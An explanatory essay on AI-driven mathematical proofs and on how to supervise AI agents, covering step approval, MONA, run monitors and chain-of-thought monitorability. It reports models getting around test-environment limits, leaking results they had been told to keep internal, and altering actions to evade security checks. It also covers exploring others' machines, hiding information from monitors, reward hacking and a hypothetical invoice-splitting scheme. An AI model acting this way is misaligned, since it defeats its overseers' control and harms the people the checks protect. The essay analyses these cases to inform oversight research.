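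Patience explains much of the rest. Scientific American points out that even people who looked for a counterexample would be unlikely to follow such a tedious path without any sign of success. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that the model's reasoning cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the original reasoning was 20 times as long as its 120-page summary, at a price of $50 per million tokens. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate covers only the successful run. Even if 99 other runs had failed at the same cost, the total would be about $10,000.

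When persisting with a plan takes little effort, different plans become worth trying. A mathematician who expects a one-in-100 chance of success after six months' work will sensibly choose another problem, and so will her colleagues. Such plans can remain untried for decades even if every expert could describe how to begin.

Patience doesn't explain why the model searched in the right direction, though. If it had trusted Erdős, it would have spent all its tokens looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Shankar noticed that most of the published reasoning is aimed at finding a counterexample. He suggests some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructions. Models are not always this bold. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made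 little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem. They got further by making the problem sound easier than it was. The model may well have learned from human text to give up on problems that people consider too hard.

Some atypical routes don't require much stamina. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another of Erdős's problems, on sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. People had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. The model took a different approach, and Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a proof of less than a page. People had probably become too used to starting from Erdős's framing, since a lack of endurance can't be the main reason they missed such a short proof.

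### What OpenAI published

Outsiders can judge the proof much better than the search that led to it. OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought, which Smithsonian Magazine calls a "rewritten summary", but didn't release the model's original output. The mathematics in the proof that the experts read came from a single run, but people had improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

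The rewriting may partly explain why the experts thought the model reasoned much as a mathematician would. They could see the path that was kept and an edited portion of the trajectory, and someone who condenses a long record will tend to keep the passages that make sense and tidy the ones that don't.

The successful run may also not have been the first attempt. In its announcement, OpenAI did not state how many runs came before it or how much computing power it used. The company later charted how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the internal model succeeds about half the time with the most computation. If those runs follow the same route as the original one, a plan that no person completed in 80 years is an ordinary outcome for this model.

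The case is also a selected one. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from running models through whole lists of problems. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported solving nine of 353. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number for OpenAI's October release at 372 out of about 4,000, many of them only partial solutions. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts. The failures seldom become public, and neither do most of the false proofs that Wood says many mathematicians know from experience.

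Choosing a famous open problem introduces another selection effect, which better disclosure wouldn't remove. People haven't managed to solve such a problem, so any solution is guaranteed to be somewhat atypical. The unit distance proof shows that recognisable steps can make up an atypical plan, but not how often they do.

Problems that people solved long ago are better for comparing AI proofs with human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) makes this comparison for the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, by looking at which results each proof cites. Citations are a reasonable stand-in for a plan because they show what a proof builds on, regardless of its wording. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and the pattern held across models. Divergence was also more likely for propositions with more complex proofs. This is some evidence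 that AI proofs take different routes from human ones even when nobody chose the problem for its difficulty. However, models with similar training should produce similar proofs, and a mathematician today might also prove many of these propositions differently from Euclid.

### Is human creativity any different?

Some psychologists think human creativity also reaches unprecedented results through ordinary steps. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first programs to prove theorems, argued in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958) that creative thinking is a kind of problem solving and requires no special mental process. In their account, people call problem solving creative when the product is new and valuable, when the thinker has to reject accepted ideas, when the work takes great persistence, or when the problem was vague to begin with.

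The psychologist Robert Weisberg supported this view with case studies, beginning with his book *Creativity: Genius and Other Myths* (1986). For example, James Watson and Francis Crick approached the structure of DNA by building models and considering helices, as Linus Pauling had recently done for proteins. An informed colleague could have followed each move. The unit distance proof fits the description well. It starts from Erdős's grid, contradicts his belief about the answer and requires a lot of persistence. The problem was precisely stated, so the model didn't have to work out what to ask.

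The main objection is that some discoveries depend on insight, a sudden change in how a person sees the problem, which a series of ordinary steps wouldn't produce. In a 1987 experiment, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings tended to rise gradually on algebra problems, but on insight puzzles they rose little until people found the answer.

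A sudden feeling doesn't prove that the process behind it was sudden, since people have poor access to their own thinking. In 1981, Weisberg and Joseph Alba had also tested a favourite example of insight, a puzzle in which people try to join nine dots arranged in a square with four connected straight lines. Most people still failed after being told that the lines could go outside the square, although the usual explanation of the puzzle's difficulty is that people wrongly assume they can't. The problem was still hard without the false assumption, much as Sawin thought experts would still have real work to do after his hint.

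The model's published reasoning could support either side. Shankar describes the model running quickly through ideas from many areas until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", and then working out the proof methodically. The idea in that paragraph might be an insight or one more guess that happened to be good. Readers can't tell which, because the published reasoning is an edited summary.

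Insight may be a separate process, but this would affect the comparison less than one might expect, because people who have a sudden insight can usually explain it afterwards in steps that others recognise. If Weisberg is roughly right, human mathematicians also reach unprecedented results by recognisable steps, and machines are unusual mainly in how many such routes they can try.

### A route that people had already mapped

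A later proof seems to have required patience more than a surprising idea. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces rest on sound mathematics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

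Experts knew where this route led, and the obstacle was the amount of difficult work it required. Choosing it didn't require doubting a common belief or bringing in a distant field. On Witten's account, the general plan was typical of what specialists would have done if there had been more of them, and the model did the work.

His judgement covers the programme more than the details. The model's written proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI hadn't released it by 10 November, when the committee of five physicists it had convened declared itself satisfied. The committee had checked that a formal version, about a million lines of code, corresponds to the problem. Its members said they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof, so it may depart from Balaban's route in places they haven't noticed.

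## What approving single steps can and cannot guarantee

Supervising an agent would be much easier if a plan, like a proof, were sound whenever each of its steps was. The case for approving an agent's work step by step assumes that this is so:

1. An agent's steps resemble things people write and do, so people can judge them.
2. Someone judges each step before the agent takes it and blocks the unacceptable ones.
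3. So any plan the agent completes is acceptable.

Approving single steps can guarantee that a whole run obeys some rules. If a checker blocks every step that deletes a customer's record, no run of any length will delete one. A checker can also enforce an invariant, which here means a rule about the state of the books, if the books obey the rule at the start and the checker blocks every step that would break it. "No order has more than one invoice" is an invariant. Enforcing it would stop the agent that slices invoices, but it would also stop honest clerks from billing separately for separate deliveries.

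But someone has to think of the rule first, and the checker needs enough information to apply it. A checker that is given only a new invoice for 4,900 can't determine whether there are two other invoices for the same order. A list of forbidden steps also won't help much if each step is ordinary and only the combination is objectionable.

### Plans that people can read

One answer is to have people judge the plan as well as the steps. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) pointed out that the language agents of the time stored their goals, beliefs and plans as plain sentences in a file. Every action therefore belonged to a larger plan that people could read. A second model could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and a bad grade would automatically stop the agent. They expected the plans to remain readable even in very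 unfamiliar situations. For example, a deep-sea mining agent that met an unknown intelligent species might wrongly keep mining, but it would still write down its reasons.

They also put numbers on the benefit. An earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 10% chance that humanity would permanently lose control to advanced AI, if such AI is developed. It multiplies four probabilities:

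0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The first is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the second is that some systems then seek power. The third is that they succeed on a global scale, and the fourth is that this is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents lowered the first three. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second gives 0.05%, while more modest reductions give 1.9%. They offered both figures as illustrations, and neither deserves much weight because one is nearly 40 times the other.

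Some of their reasons are weaker now. They contrasted language agents, which receive a goal in plain words, with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which may exploit a badly chosen reward. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so badly chosen rewards are a problem again. They also argued that the model inside an agent has no incentive to mislead anyone, because nothing indicates to it that its outputs drive an agent's actions. But current models often comment on their situation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the reasoning of Astra, a model released in September 2026, showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks. And a scaffold that divides a job into separate calls may never write down the whole plan.

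Process supervision applies a similar idea to training. Ought (2022) defined a process-based system as one in which people understand how the task breaks down into parts and supervise the reasoning steps directly. An outcome-based system learns from final results. Ought illustrated the process-based approach with archaeologists, who can't look up the age of the first stone tools but trust their estimate because they trust the method, which dates the surrounding sediment from the magnetism of its minerals. Ought hoped that supervising the process would help with questions that have no early answer, such as long-range forecasts, and would later keep powerful systems from gaming the measures of success.

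OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that rewarding individual steps worked significantly better than rewarding correct final answers, even when measured by how many final answers were correct. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, since the model learns to follow a process people have approved. But mathematics is the most favourable case, because a step in office work can be correct and still serve a bad purpose.

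### Harmless, or worth doing?

A manager reviewing a step can ask whether it would do harm, or ask why anyone would want to do it. For example, in one step the invoice scaffold records a maximum invoice of 5,000. This harms nobody, so a manager who asks only about harm will approve it. If she asks what the limit is for, she has to find out about the second signature, and then she may well object. If she can't find a reason for the limit, she won't approve the step either.

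Whether the manager asks if a step is harmful or what it is for matters most when she doesn't understand the step. If she asks only about harm, she will approve it because nothing seems wrong with it. She will hold it back if she needs to know its purpose, which makes it much harder to assemble a plan from steps whose purpose nobody understands.

The stricter question requires the manager to know the job well enough to think ahead, and she will turn down good ideas that she doesn't understand. She must also still ask about harm, since a threatening letter to a customer might look like a very promising way to get paid.

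*Thoughts on process-based supervision* sketches how training could use judgements of this kind. The AI prints one small step at a time, such as a proposal to group the patents on a type of sensor by technical approach. Overseers occasionally pick a printout at random, decide how much they like it compared with the alternatives, and train the AI on their verdict. Even if they check only one step in 1,000, they have a 45% chance of seeing at least one split in a single run when an agent splits 600 orders per run, and a 99.8% chance over ten runs. Seeing a split only helps if they realise what it is for.

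### Training for the next step only

According to a note added to that post in January 2025, the idea is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it in *MONA* to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want, and it is multi-step if at least two steps are necessary to earn the reward. The invoice scheme fits this definition because recording a limit brings in no money until something divides the orders.

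Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for what comes after it:

value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a prediction of how useful a step will be, made without seeing what the step led to. The training itself is short-sighted, so any foresight comes from the overseer.

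Suppose an agent can either phone a customer about missing paperwork or record an unexplained invoice limit. The overseer gives the phone call 3 points and the limit 0. Later payments add 5 points after the call and 9 after the limit. Ordinary training uses the totals, so the agent learns to record the limit, which scores 9 against 8 for the call. MONA uses only the overseer's scores, so the agent learns to phone. The overseer has prevented the scheme without detecting it, because they saw no use for its first step.

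The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small environments, with the same supervision for both:

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad programs pass | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Decisions that depend on nationality | Nearly the best decisions possible without it |
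| Push one box into a hole in a grid world, watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

The loan test is the most relevant to approving single steps. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. Agents with ordinary training rarely triggered it, yet they scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agents' performance fell sharply. Their summaries had conveyed the nationality in a hidden form, though each one read normally.

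One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the agents to hide things. The researchers reversed the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the agents for mentioning nationality, but the agents still conveyed it indirectly. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention it.

MONA's benefit disappears if the approval depends on results. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model finished each loan application, the copy's score served as the approval for the summary, and the hidden information came back. This is a serious practical constraint, because approval based on measured results is the easiest kind to automate. The safest overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the job herself. The experiments used a looser standard, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent. She could also delegate the prediction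 to a betting market, but traders might back a step because they foresee that a scheme will work.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents will miss some excellent strategies. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move in a 2016 Go match that experts first took for a blunder. A MONA agent could also have missed the unit distance proof, since an overseer with Tsimerman's judgement might well have given a low score to the step of raising the degree. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still notice and fix.

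MONA doesn't make plans human-typical either, because a constant preference for the step overseers like best compounds over a run. Overseers can at least see a purpose in every step, but they may still approve a bad one, so the researchers advise keeping each step small enough to judge accurately. MONA also only removes an incentive, so a model that learned to pursue long schemes in some other part of its training may continue to do so.

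The main follow-up, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found that a realistic overseer is hard to build. It confirmed from the original team's released data that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of runs in the grid world, and MONA in none. But the MONA figure relied on an overseer that already knew the right behaviour. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. With the best classifier, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. As Heath says, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The pilot was also very small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single run.

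### A model that kept trying

The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture also showed how approval of single actions can fail in practice. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it for other tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for another way. In one case it spent an hour getting around the limits of its test environment, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company, following instead the instructions of a public benchmark that required public submissions.

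In another case, a security check blocked one of the model's actions, and the model altered the action until the check no longer detected it. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. That is true of the automatic check, which covered only the actions and not the model's reasons for them. But the model wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check, and a person who read this would have had good reason to stop it. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against checking actions in isolation than against having people read each step in context.

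Repeated attempts also make an agent more likely to get past an imperfect check. If a check catches 95% of forbidden actions and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Halting the run after the third blocked attempt lowers that chance to 14%. A check that treats each action as new can't do even this simple counting.

OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks each run in progress for signs that the model is evading a limit. The monitor can halt the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

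To test the new safeguards, OpenAI re-created a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that the misses were all of low severity, but it gives no rates. Among the misses, the model explored other computers without a good reason, and tried and failed to explore other employees' machines. It also issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. That seems more serious than "low severity" suggests. The test results are also uncertain because the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed.

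OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion. That result covers only monitored internal use, not the evaluation in which agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month.

### Reading the whole run

Reviewers who see the whole trajectory can catch much of what step-by-step approval misses. A manager who sees the supplier guides, the 5,000 limit and the divided orders together has enough information to recognise the plan. If the run is short and its reasoning is informative, this may work about as well as supervising a person.

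A run of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at a normal pace, and some runs are several times that long. Companies therefore have AI systems do most of the reading. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of records after disclosing, from 23 September 2026 onwards, that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government and other websites. The review reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day.

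People then see mainly what the monitor flags, so false alarms matter a lot. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor gave serious flags to 34 of Astra's 54,218 responses, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose there were 34 serious cases and another monitor caught them all, but also raised a false alarm on 1% of the rest. There would be about 540 false alarms, and only one alarm in 17 would be real. Reviewers who clear sixteen harmless cases for every real one are likely to get careless. Lowering the threshold for flags wouldn't help, because less serious flags already appeared on 13.6% of the tasks, or about 7,400.

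OpenAI has a separate, higher category for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Astra has triggered it only in false alarms and artificial tests, which is somewhat reassuring. However, in the simulation the model wrote only the final turn of each conversation, with the earlier turns fixed, so the simulation could hardly have shown a plan that developed over many turns.

The monitor also has to check for the right things. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss slow, undramatic attempts, coordination visible only at the group level, agents' changes to their own logs, and unintended uses of authorised tools. He suggests treating a second attempt after a refusal as a warning sign. He also worries about agents whose reach grows gradually until they are doing far more than anyone agreed to, and he thinks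 the quality of the boundary a monitor checks against limits how well it can work.

The invoice agent would test that boundary. It has permission to use all its tools, and nobody refuses any of its requests. It defeats a control that belongs to the customers, but OpenAI's monitor looks for attempts to evade the user's limits or a safety boundary. Even if the monitor halted the run, the alert would go to the company that wanted to be paid sooner. An employee there might review the invoices, find nothing he considers a breach, and let the agent continue.

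### When the reasoning says less

Reading whole runs works best if the agent writes down why it acts. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model's monitorability has declined, meaning that monitors find it harder to tell what the model is doing from the available record.

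OpenAI compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Monitors that saw the reasoning generally did substantially better than those that saw only actions. However, monitors that read the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often omits what the monitor needs. Comparing reasoning of equal length closed much of the gap, but not everywhere. In one set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as routine engineering, while its predecessor had described it as bypassing the rule.

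The researchers added a patient's opinion to some health questions to see whether it changed Astra's answer. It did, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discussed this problem in 2023 and thought it less worrying because they couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so here the answer was a better guide to the opinion's influence than the reasoning was.

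Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. When users asked it to reason in a particular form or avoid certain words, it complied in 60.9% of cases about 1,000 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of such cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model with this ability could in principle use it to mislead a monitor.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The first point applies to the evasion results but not to the shorter reasoning, which appeared in tests without that instruction. In the evasion tests, a sensitive monitor that knew the setting and saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so a plan that requires such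 reasoning should still leave a trace.

A monitor can recognise an obviously harmful action, such as destroying data, even if the agent writes down little of its reasoning. Missing reasoning matters most when the actions look normal. Someone who sees only an agent's invoices may be unable to tell a billing error from a strategy, just as deliberately poor research can look like honest failure. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Deciding to send smaller invoices takes little reasoning, so Astra may be able to do it without writing any.

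*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, predicts that this kind of monitoring will very likely stop serving its present purpose within a year. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking its design further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

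OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well outside training. It is looking into monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. If these work, supervisors would depend less on whether an agent's steps read like a person's.
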